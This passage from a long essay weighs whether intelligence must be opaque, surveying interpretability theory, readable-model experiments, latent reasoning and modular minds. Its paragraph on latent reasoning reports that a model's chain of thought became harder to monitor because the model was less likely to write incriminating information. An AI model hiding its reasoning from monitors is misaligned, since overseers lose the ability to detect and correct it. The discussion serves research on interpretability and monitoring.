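His comparison of local and global explanations is more useful. If accuracy is measured by the largest error, the best explanation of a given length for a function's behavior near one input is at least as accurate as the best explanation of that length for its behavior everywhere. So each answer might have a short explanation even if the whole system has none. Attribution graphs use this local approach, covering one prompt at a time.

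### What no procedure can decide

Some arguments for unavoidable opacity come from logic. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of the checker's answer. *Rice's theorem* extends this result to every question about what programs compute, except questions with the same answer for all programs. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints "rabbit". If one could, it could be used to find out whether any program P stops, by checking a new program that runs P silently and then prints "rabbit".

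In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) consider Rice's theorem an ideal tool for proving limits on what people can deduce about AI, within its assumptions. A single pass through a network does not meet those assumptions, because it always stops after a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs. Trying every input would answer any question about the outputs, though nobody could do this in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The theorem does apply to a language model that can run forever with unlimited external memory, but it rules out only a single method that works for every program. People can still understand particular programs, as programmers do with much ordinary software, to which the theorem applies equally.

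Roman Yampolskiy has also argued that advanced systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain both accurately and comprehensibly. Brcic and Yampolskiy list this *unexplainability* as unproven, and note that the argument equates explanation with proof. It relies on results such as Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But we can always prove that a network gives a certain output for a certain input by working through its arithmetic. This proof has billions of steps, so the difficulty is again length. Explanations are also rarely proofs. A doctor can explain a fever by attributing it to an infection without proving that the infection caused it.

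A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, also in the survey, shows that every formal system that proves only true statements has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that any particular string is complex, meaning that no short program prints it. Suppose such a system could prove that some particular string has no program shorter than a billion bits. A short program could then search the system's proofs until it found one like this and print the string, which would contradict the proof. The same reasoning applies to the function that a particular network computes.

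If a description can be any program, nobody will ever prove that a given large network has no short description, although somebody could disprove this by finding one. So no proof of this type can refute the strong contingent claim. Proofs are possible for narrower kinds of description. Håstad showed that no small, shallow circuit can tell whether a long input has an odd number of 1s, but "count them" explains the function perfectly well.

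### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of the network. In one of their problems, the researcher is given a network, an input and a number u, and must find at most u units that on their own give the same output for that input as the whole network. Testing every set of units would work in principle, but a network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ sets, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years.

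Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-hard*. A quick method that solved it for every network would also give quick methods for many famous problems in scheduling and route planning, and nobody has found such methods in decades of trying. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They found that many other questions about circuits are at least as hard. Restricting the search to shallow networks does not remove the difficulty, and for many of the questions neither does accepting an approximate answer.

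These results concern the worst case, so they show that any quick method would fail on some networks. Adolfi and colleagues chose this approach because little is known about which networks are typical, and they think the failures of current methods suggest that real networks are hard to explain too. But training is also hard in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a network of three units can fit a set of examples. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights, because they need only a good fit and their data are not the worst possible. NP-hardness alone therefore does not show that explanation is hopeless.

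Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier questions with useful answers. For example, a researcher can delete a network's units one at a time until its output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the original output and contains at least one unit it cannot do without, though it may also contain units that do nothing. In a network of 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 tests. The hardness results have not made other researchers give up. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites them in work on finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

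In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) made the bolder claim that explaining minds through their circuits would still face an "intrinsic and irreducible computational hardness" even if every other obstacle disappeared. However, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham point out that this analysis covered only abstract networks and cannot guide the search for circuits in artificial ones.

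The result of a hard search can also be short. Anyone can check a proposed circuit for one input by running it, so a circuit found by insight or luck is as good as one found by systematic search. NP-hardness describes how effort grows across an infinite family of networks, so no single network is NP-hard. Researchers can find out how hard a particular network is to explain only by trying to explain it.

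### Rules without shortcuts

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has drawn attention to systems that are simple to describe but seem impossible to predict. His Rule 30 applies to a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell copies its left neighbour's value. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that value. Starting from a single 1, the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any obvious pattern. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can predict its outcome much faster than running it. He suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing the middle cell's value.

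If thinking is irreducible, nobody can predict a mind's conclusions without going through about as many steps as the mind does. Each step can still be explained, however. In the cellular automaton Rule 30, for example, the rule and the previous row explain why the middle cell is 1 at a given step. A single pass through a network's layers takes a fraction of a second, so there is little need for a shortcut to predict the result. Irreducibility matters more when a language model writes thousands of tokens, reading its own output as it goes.

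Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, find a related difficulty in training. They compare the changing weights to complex systems in nature, such as those that physicists and biologists study, and identify three properties that make training hard to follow:

- Small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, just as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side.
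- Training involves feedback.
- The outcome is sensitive to the training data.

Stein and Raidl argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some opacity may be irreducible. By "irreducible" they mean that engineers could not eliminate the opacity, whereas Wolfram uses the word for processes that have no shortcuts. They also doubt that Kolmogorov complexity is the right tool for studying opacity, since mathematicians devised it for idealised computers.

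Their argument concerns *learning opacity*, a broader version of Søgaard's training-opacity, rather than the opacity of the finished network. They think progress on the first would probably help with the second. But people can often explain a result without being able to retrace how it came about. The network that learned addition might have settled on other frequencies if it had started from different weights, and the same formulas would still have explained it. Some supporters of the contingent claim in fact recommend changing how networks learn.

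### Whether there are rules to find

All these arguments assume that an explanation of a network would be shorter than the network. The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein rejected this assumption in a 2020 paper. They call networks "glass boxes" because every weight is open to inspection. Schoeman disputes their complaint that people demand readable rules from networks that have none.

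Their argument depends on a distinction between two ways of fitting data. An *ideal-fit* model finds the rule that generated the data, while a *direct-fit* model fits the examples and fills in the gaps between them. Suppose the data are the squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The ideal fit is the rule y = x², and a simple direct fit joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The lines are never off by more than 0.0025 between 0 and 1. The direct fit fails beyond the data, because extending the last line to x = 2 gives 2.9 instead of 4.

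Hasson and colleagues think that brains and neural networks both work by direct fit. On their view, both seem to grasp rules because they have so many examples that almost any new case falls between old ones. Such a system needs great capacity and a lot of data, and they point out that a cubic millimetre of cortex has millions of adjustable connections and that a child hears several million words a year. If they are right, there is no short rule behind a network's answer.

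Direct fit cannot describe every network, because the one that learned addition began with 113 unrelated symbols and training gave it a method that people can write down. Direct fit may still describe much of what larger networks do. Schoeman objects more generally that filling gaps between examples works only if the world has some structure that connects them. A network that does it well must therefore have picked up that structure, and people should be able to describe it too. The fact that a case fell within the range of the examples is a reason to trust the network's answer, but it does not explain why the network gave that answer and not another.

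Schoeman supports this with Dennett's account of *real patterns*. For Dennett, data contain a pattern if they can be described more efficiently than by listing every item. His main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. Some small arrangements, called gliders, travel across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy any glider that hits them. Someone who knows this can say "the eater will consume the glider" without calculating any cells. A lone glider's path is easy to predict, even though Life can run any program and so, by Turing's theorem, no procedure can predict how every starting arrangement will end.

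Dennett also imagines a chess computer of about ten trillion cells, built from gliders and eaters. Nobody could follow it cell by cell, but someone who treated it as a chess player trying to win could usefully predict its moves. Schoeman therefore expects a network's patterns to be translatable too, unless somebody shows otherwise.

This reply establishes less than Schoeman needs. A description can be shorter than a complete list and still be far too long to be useful, just as a huge file compressed to half its size is still huge. The chess example is also unusually favourable, because people already had the concepts of chess. Even so, knowing that a player wants to win does not explain why it chose one strong move over another. Nor would it be enough to predict the moves of a player much better than any human, since anyone who could reliably predict them could play equally well.

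### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays at that strength, so it is a good test of whether people can learn what a network has discovered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. A journal published a later version as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

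Schut and colleagues represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activation space. They searched for directions that separated lines of play AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected, and kept the concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. Without being given a description of the concepts in words, the grandmasters solved puzzles that illustrated them, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

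In the 2023 version, all four players scored higher in the last phase than in the first, rising from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each phase had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so these are gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The player who started at zero could not have done worse, and his gain is almost half of the total. Schut and colleagues report no control group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice or slightly easier puzzles may explain part of the improvement.

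The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that people can learn new concepts from a network, and even weaker evidence that those concepts have short descriptions. A grandmaster may pick up a feel for certain moves from AlphaZero without being able to say what they have in common, in which case the skill remains partly opaque. The study may also have left out the concepts that are hardest to explain, because Schut and colleagues discarded those that another network could not learn from examples.

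Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason to think that many concepts would be hard to teach. They examined a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which they credit with the network's superior play. They call what they found in the deeper layers alien. That may be too strong, because a search for familiar concepts can't distinguish ideas people could never grasp from ideas no chess player has had yet.

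## Building readable networks and measuring what is lost

The chess studies don't show whether a more readable network could have played as well as AlphaZero. Researchers have built readable systems for tables of data, images and language, and the loss in performance has varied greatly.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Many American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS with a three-rule model. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a male aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models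 had similar accuracy and similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

Nobody wrote those rules by hand. A program called CORELS searched for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ sets the penalty for length. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in the worst case, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data because mathematical shortcuts let it eliminate most lists without trying them.

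Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always has to be traded for interpretability, and cites a 2018 competition on credit scoring. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, yet models that people could read directly did just as well. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

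COMPAS is a poor test of whether opaque models predict better than readable ones. As Rudin points out, experts designed it without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owners published it. A readable model that matches COMPAS therefore shows only that the secrecy was unnecessary. Readable models also predict rearrest about as well as standard machine-learning methods do, which is more relevant evidence.

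Rudin gives a general reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many different models are usually about equally accurate. If there are enough of them and they differ enough, at least one is probably simple enough to read. Rudin suspects that such large, varied sets of models are common, because very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

How well the argument holds depends on the task. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on later events that no questionnaire records, so even the best model can capture only some broad trends, and three rules may be enough for those. By contrast, people agree about what most photographs show, and a classifier can be right nearly every time, but only if it can handle odd angles, bad light and unusual breeds of dog. Many classifiers may do this equally well without any of them being short.

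Each column in a table, such as age or number of prior offences, is also a concept that somebody defined before training began. A single pixel or letter means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels would be useless even though it would be easy to read. A network that works with images or text has to construct its own concepts, and most of the difficulty of explaining the network comes from those concepts.

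Rudin agrees that short rules about pixels make no sense, and suggests another way to make image networks readable. Chen, Li and colleagues added a layer to the end of an image network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of the training photographs. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These comparisons are actually the last step of the computation, and the networks were about as accurate as they were without the extra layer. But ordinary hidden layers still produce the features being compared, so the comparisons don't explain why two heads count as alike, which is close to von Neumann's question about what makes two triangles look similar.

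### Rewarding units for being selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, altered the units throughout an image network and measured what happened to its accuracy. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

s = (a − r) / (a + r)

Here a is the unit's average activation for the class of images that activates it most, and r is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A score of 1 means the unit responds to only one class, and 0 means it responds equally to all. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to minimise L − αS, where L is the usual loss and S is the average index. A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

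In ResNet18, a standard image network, even the smallest reward for selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos tried significantly reduced accuracy on new images, and the largest cut it from about 52 per cent to about 25. Penalising selectivity at first raised accuracy, from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent as the average selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy was still no worse than normal when the index had fallen to 0.12. In a smaller network trained on easier images, the index could fall by a factor of 20 while reducing accuracy by only about 2 per cent. The most selective combinations of units that Leavitt and Morcos could find also became less selective, so selectivity had not simply shifted from single units to combinations.

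If a unit that responds to one class is a readable unit, these networks lost a lot by becoming more readable. But the selectivity index is only a rough proxy for readability, as the exclusive-or network from the beginning shows. Its first hidden unit counts the ones in the input. That count is always one when the correct output is 1, and either zero or two, averaging one, when the correct output is 0. Because the two averages are equal, the unit has a selectivity index of 0, even though it is easy to understand.

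Image networks are likely to have many units like this. A unit that detects wheels would respond to cars, lorries and bicycles, so it would score low for class selectivity even though its meaning is clear. Rewarding selectivity makes a network less likely to share such features between classes, which may be why accuracy fell. Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied the reward or penalty to only the last three layers, so the cause probably isn't just that early layers come too soon to know the class. Their experiment is good evidence that networks need units that serve several classes, but much weaker evidence that they need units people can't interpret.

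### Networks with few connections

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find clean features after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed the training so that the network had less opportunity to mix meanings. They trained small transformers on Python code and held most of the weights at exactly zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. They started with all the weights and usually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest networks. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units.

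To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the network has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could do it alone, with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. They then counted its nonzero weights. Circuits in the sparse networks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or *dense*, networks that predicted code equally well. Disabling just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

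The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. At the end of the quoted text, the network's attention uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value from there, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the list gets longer. If the detector gives 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a list inside another list has an average of 0.2 after ten tokens, and a simple list has 0.1. After 40 tokens the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the network should mistake it for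 a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested the complete network and found that it did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense networks of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts an unexpected error is much more likely to be faithful than one that only fits the behaviour it came from.

That confidence isn't justified for every small circuit. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the work on simple English stories and again usually found smaller circuits in sparse networks. But Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The network had no reason to do this task, yet the search still assembled a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95 per cent accurate. The genuine task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10 units.

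Another of Drori's tests used sentences about two people, in which the final pronoun had to match the first person. The search used only examples with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Many circuits did this and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The original network was right in 81 per cent of those cases, so it must have used a different method. Drori attributes the problem to the circuit search, not the sparse training. Drori also set disabled units to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The comparison of circuit sizes therefore needs repeating with a stricter search, but the bracket result is more reliable because Gao and colleagues checked it on the whole network.

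### What the sparse networks cost

Among networks with the same total number of weights, Gao and colleagues found the trade-off between performance and readability that Rudin calls a myth. Holding more weights at zero made the circuits smaller but the networks worse at predicting code. Widening a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. A wider network gives training more places to put each connection and leaves fewer connections per unit. A larger network can therefore be both more capable and more readable than a smaller one.

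Gao and colleagues could keep the networks readable only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense networks of comparable ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that both problems remain.

Much of the loss has little to do with intelligence. The chips that run neural networks are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they gain almost nothing when zeros are scattered through the blocks. Gao and colleagues think even specially designed chips would handle scattered connections less efficiently than solid blocks, because scattered connections need more wiring. Other losses may be temporary. For example, many units go permanently inactive during training, which better methods might prevent.

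Two other observations by Gao and colleagues are more troubling for the claim that opacity is contingent. Even in sparse networks, particularly on harder tasks, some concepts remain spread over several units that also have other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may always be an advantage, although much wider networks might eliminate it. They also accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. Their tasks can't test this, because a programmer could state the correct rule for each one in a line.

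Later work has focused more on finer detail than on larger scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such networks can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes five-layer networks of width 256 trained on simple stories. Its researchers expect larger versions to recover more abstract features but have not yet trained any.

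### A readable last step for a large model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) made a different part of a far larger network readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes their model, Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. They first compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label text with them. They then inserted a layer between the main body of the network and the final step that chooses a token. This layer represents the text as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Because the list can't cover every concept in a text, the sum also includes terms for whatever the list misses.

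The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the numbers in this layer, so the score is exactly the sum of a contribution from each concept and a remainder. If the model writes "doctor", a user can see how much the concept of medicine added to that word's score, and can turn the concept down and run the model again. The concepts in Steerling are part of the calculation, whereas those found by a method that explains a network after training might be artifacts of the method.

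Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, over a range of about a thousandfold in computation. The layer slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not grow with scale. On their measures, larger models were also easier to interpret, because they predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computation.

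The company tested its own product, using measures of interpretability that it chose, so the results need independent confirmation. The benchmark comparison is also hard to interpret because Steerling was trained with less computation than its rivals, and nobody knows how it would have done with as much. A more basic problem is that the layers below the concepts are those of an ordinary transformer. They determine that a text is about medicine, or that an argument contains a mistake, and the concept layer receives only the result. Most of the intelligence is probably in those layers. The concept layer therefore shows that a network's conclusions can be expressed in human terms with little loss, whereas Gao and colleagues' much greater loss came from showing how a network reached its conclusions.

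### Thinking in words and thinking in activations

Language models can also produce a readable record, called a *chain of thought*, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. To choose each token, the model passes its activations through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in succession. For a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, so the writing is part of how the model works. Each token is chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, so it carries at most 16 bits, whereas the activations at a single position may consist of thousands of numbers.

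In *latent reasoning*, a model reasons without writing out its steps in words. It feeds its activations back in as input or, in a *looped* model, runs them through the same layers again. This saves the time needed to generate text and lets more information pass between steps, but anyone trying to follow the reasoning has only lists of numbers to work with.

A model's written reasoning leaves out everything that happens inside the layers, and a model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer. Still, if opacity were a source of ability, models should improve when researchers let them reason without words.

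Models that use latent reasoning instead of written reasoning have so far mostly become faster. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) compares several methods that train small models to solve maths problems. One earlier latent method kept 94 per cent of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed, and another kept 91 per cent at 3.9 times the speed. The paper's own method kept 97 per cent, also at 3.9 times the speed. In these tests, written reasoning was more readable and more accurate than the latent methods, but slower. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial recommendation system in which ten latent tokens replaced about 2,840 written ones, with recommendations of comparable quality.

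Latent reasoning has done better than written reasoning on some tasks. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on state tracking, which means following something through a series of changes, such as a ball under one of several cups while someone swaps them. The latent method did better on series longer than those in training, although it trailed slightly on maths problems. This is an advantage for these small models, but it hardly shows that state tracking depends on opacity. A person can track the ball in writing by noting its position after each swap, and an ordinary computer program can do so without error for as long as it runs.

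Theory suggests that latent and written reasoning have different strengths. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that latent reasoning is efficient at calculations that can run in parallel. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds if every round adds them in pairs, but 1,023 steps if they are added one after another. Written reasoning is slower here but can still reach the same total, though the difference in speed can matter a great deal in practice. Written reasoning has the advantage in problems where random sampling helps, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has, because a model can choose its tokens at random.

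Loops and written reasoning can also work together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that combining one extra loop with written reasoning improved a programming model by more than the sum of their separate gains. Further loops did not help enough to justify using them. If this holds for larger models, companies will have a reason to keep written reasoning, but also to move some of the work into loops, where it no longer appears in the text.

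What a model writes can also become less informative. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the written reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. This comparison of two models can't show that greater ability caused the difference. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looping. They were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of the steps. The pressure they describe is economic and would exist even if written reasoning could do everything that latent reasoning does.

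### A price or a barrier

None of these experiments has found a capability that only an opaque system can have. They do show that readability requires some sacrifice, and how much depends on which part of the system people want to read. The sacrifice was close to nothing for rearrest predictions, but a sparse network that writes Python needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

If the same ratio held for a language model that cost $100 million to train, a sparse version of equal ability would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and each answer would cost proportionally more too. Nobody is likely to pay that, so the largest models could stay opaque until that ratio falls, even if intelligence doesn't require opacity. But the ratio is probably higher than it needs to be, because engineers have spent decades making dense networks efficient and only a few years on readable ones.

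The absence of a barrier is also weak evidence, because nobody has yet built a fully readable network that does anything very difficult. People already had short rules for closing quotation marks, counting brackets and tracking a ball under cups. Recognising faces or judging jokes would be a harder test. A sparse network that did these tasks as well as a dense one, with circuits people could follow, would be strong evidence against the claim that opacity is intrinsic to intelligence. If the circuits for such tasks kept growing however wide the network became, that would be the first experimental sign that the claim is true of those tasks.

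## Parts that hide their workings from one another

The sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained were easier to read because each unit depended on only a few others. Programmers seek a similar benefit when they divide a program into parts that hide their workings from one another. Several theories of mind hold that brains have divisions like these. If every intelligent system needs them, intelligence requires a kind of opacity between parts. That would support the claim that intelligence is intrinsically opaque to observers only if the divisions also made a system harder for people to explain.

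### Why programmers hide things

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that indexes titles. The program prints every rotation of every title in alphabetical order, so that readers can find *Pride and Prejudice* under "Prejudice" as well as "Pride". The conventional design has one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing the titles. These modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, which pack four characters into each storage location. In the alternative design, one module stores the titles and answers requests from the others, such as for the third letter of the second word of title 10. The other modules do not depend on how it stores the letters.

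Storing one character per location instead of four would require changes to every module of the conventional program, but only to the storage module of the alternative. Parnas also thought the alternative was easier to understand, though he called this a subjective judgement. To understand the conventional printing module, a person has to know something about how the program reads, rotates and sorts. When every part has access to everything, each part can come to depend on details of the others, until people can understand the program only as a whole.

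Hiding doesn't make the computer more capable. Parnas notes that the two designs could produce identical machine code, because the divisions exist for the people who write, change and read the program. Hiding can slow a program down, since the modules spend time passing requests to one another. He therefore recommends tools that remove this overhead from the final code, even if the boundaries between modules become unclear there. This example gives no reason to think that large programs need information hiding to run, though they may need it to get built.

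### Two watchmakers

Evolution and training have no programmers who need to understand the parts, but dividing a system into parts might help them in another way. The social scientist Herbert Simon told a story in 1962 about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, the watchmaker puts down the unfinished piece and it falls apart. Tempus adds parts one by one. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch.

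Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed to finish a watch, and the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million (Simon gives 44). Hora has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, chance of finishing each ten-part subassembly undisturbed, and an interruption destroys only the one in progress. Hora needs 111 subassemblies for a watch and completes them in about 1,200 steps on average, while Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch.

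Simon argued that complex systems evolve much faster if they have stable intermediate forms. He therefore expected most complex systems to be *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their components interact strongly within each part but only weakly between parts.

The story explains why such systems might be common, but Hora's subassemblies would work just as well if their inner workings were visible. The story also applies poorly to neural networks, because engineers regularly save the weights during training and lose little work if it is interrupted. Simon pointed out that near-decomposability helps observers, who can study one part closely while describing the others only by their overall effects. He suspected that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that lack this structure.

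### Divided minds

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language comprehension depend on *encapsulated* systems, which cannot draw on most of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after a person has measured them. The rest of the mind also has limited access to what happens inside these systems, so people can understand a sentence without being able to report how they analysed its sounds and grammar.

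Fodor's main reason for encapsulation was speed. If the visual system had to search everything a person knows about panthers before identifying one, the person might not react in time. A visual system with unlimited access to a person's beliefs and wishes could also make them see what they expect or want to see.

Fodor thought that only part of the mind works this way. He held that the central processes people use to decide what to believe are not encapsulated, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. He thought this wide access was why scientists had made so little progress in explaining reasoning, and that encapsulated systems were easier to study. His account gives a reason to expect intelligence to be opaque to observers, but the cause would be openness between the parts rather than information hiding.

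Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a collection of *agencies*, groups of simple processes with their own tasks. He warned against giving agencies too much power over one another. If the agency responsible for work could switch off hunger and sleep, the person would get more done for a while and then die. If people could switch on the pleasure of success directly, they would have no reason to achieve anything. These dangers arise when one agency can change another, so they are reasons to restrict control more than knowledge. But an agency that fully understood how hunger works might find a way around the restriction, much as hackers look for weaknesses by reading a program's code.

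The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the version they helped to develop. In this version, the brain has many specialised processors, for vision, language and movement among other things, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A shared channel of limited capacity, the workspace, selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all of them. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Because the channel is so narrow, people concentrating on something else may fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

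One advantage of a shared channel is that it requires fewer connections. If 100 processors all sent their results directly to one another, they would need 9,900 one-way connections, and each would receive 99 streams at once. With a workspace, they need only 200 connections, one in and one out for each processor, and all of them receive the same content. But according to Dehaene and Naccache, the workspace evolved to overcome the processors' isolation, so that they could combine their skills in new tasks. In this theory, isolation therefore hinders flexible thought, even if it makes routine processing fast.

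### A shared channel in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar channel in Anthropic's Claude models. They started by searching for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. For each layer they calculated a matrix:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Here h is the list of activations in that layer at one position in a text, and h′ is the list in the final layer at the same position or a later one. Each entry in J measures how much a small change in one number in h changes one number in h′. Averaging over 1,000 texts separates what an activation tends to make the model output from its effect in a particular context.

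The final layer determines the score of every possible next token, so J gives each token a direction in the earlier layer. Moving the activations in the direction for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely on average to write "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

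The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the model answered 6. Such replacements produced the expected answer to 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

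One exchange can also affect several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 16 types of question, exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. Exchanges tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly active in the J-space.

These results leave open whether directions outside the J-space would work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took 90 two-step questions, built a representation of each unspoken concept without using J, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers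 also prevented the swap from changing the concept's J-space activations. This is the best evidence that the model's reasoning depends on the J-space in particular.

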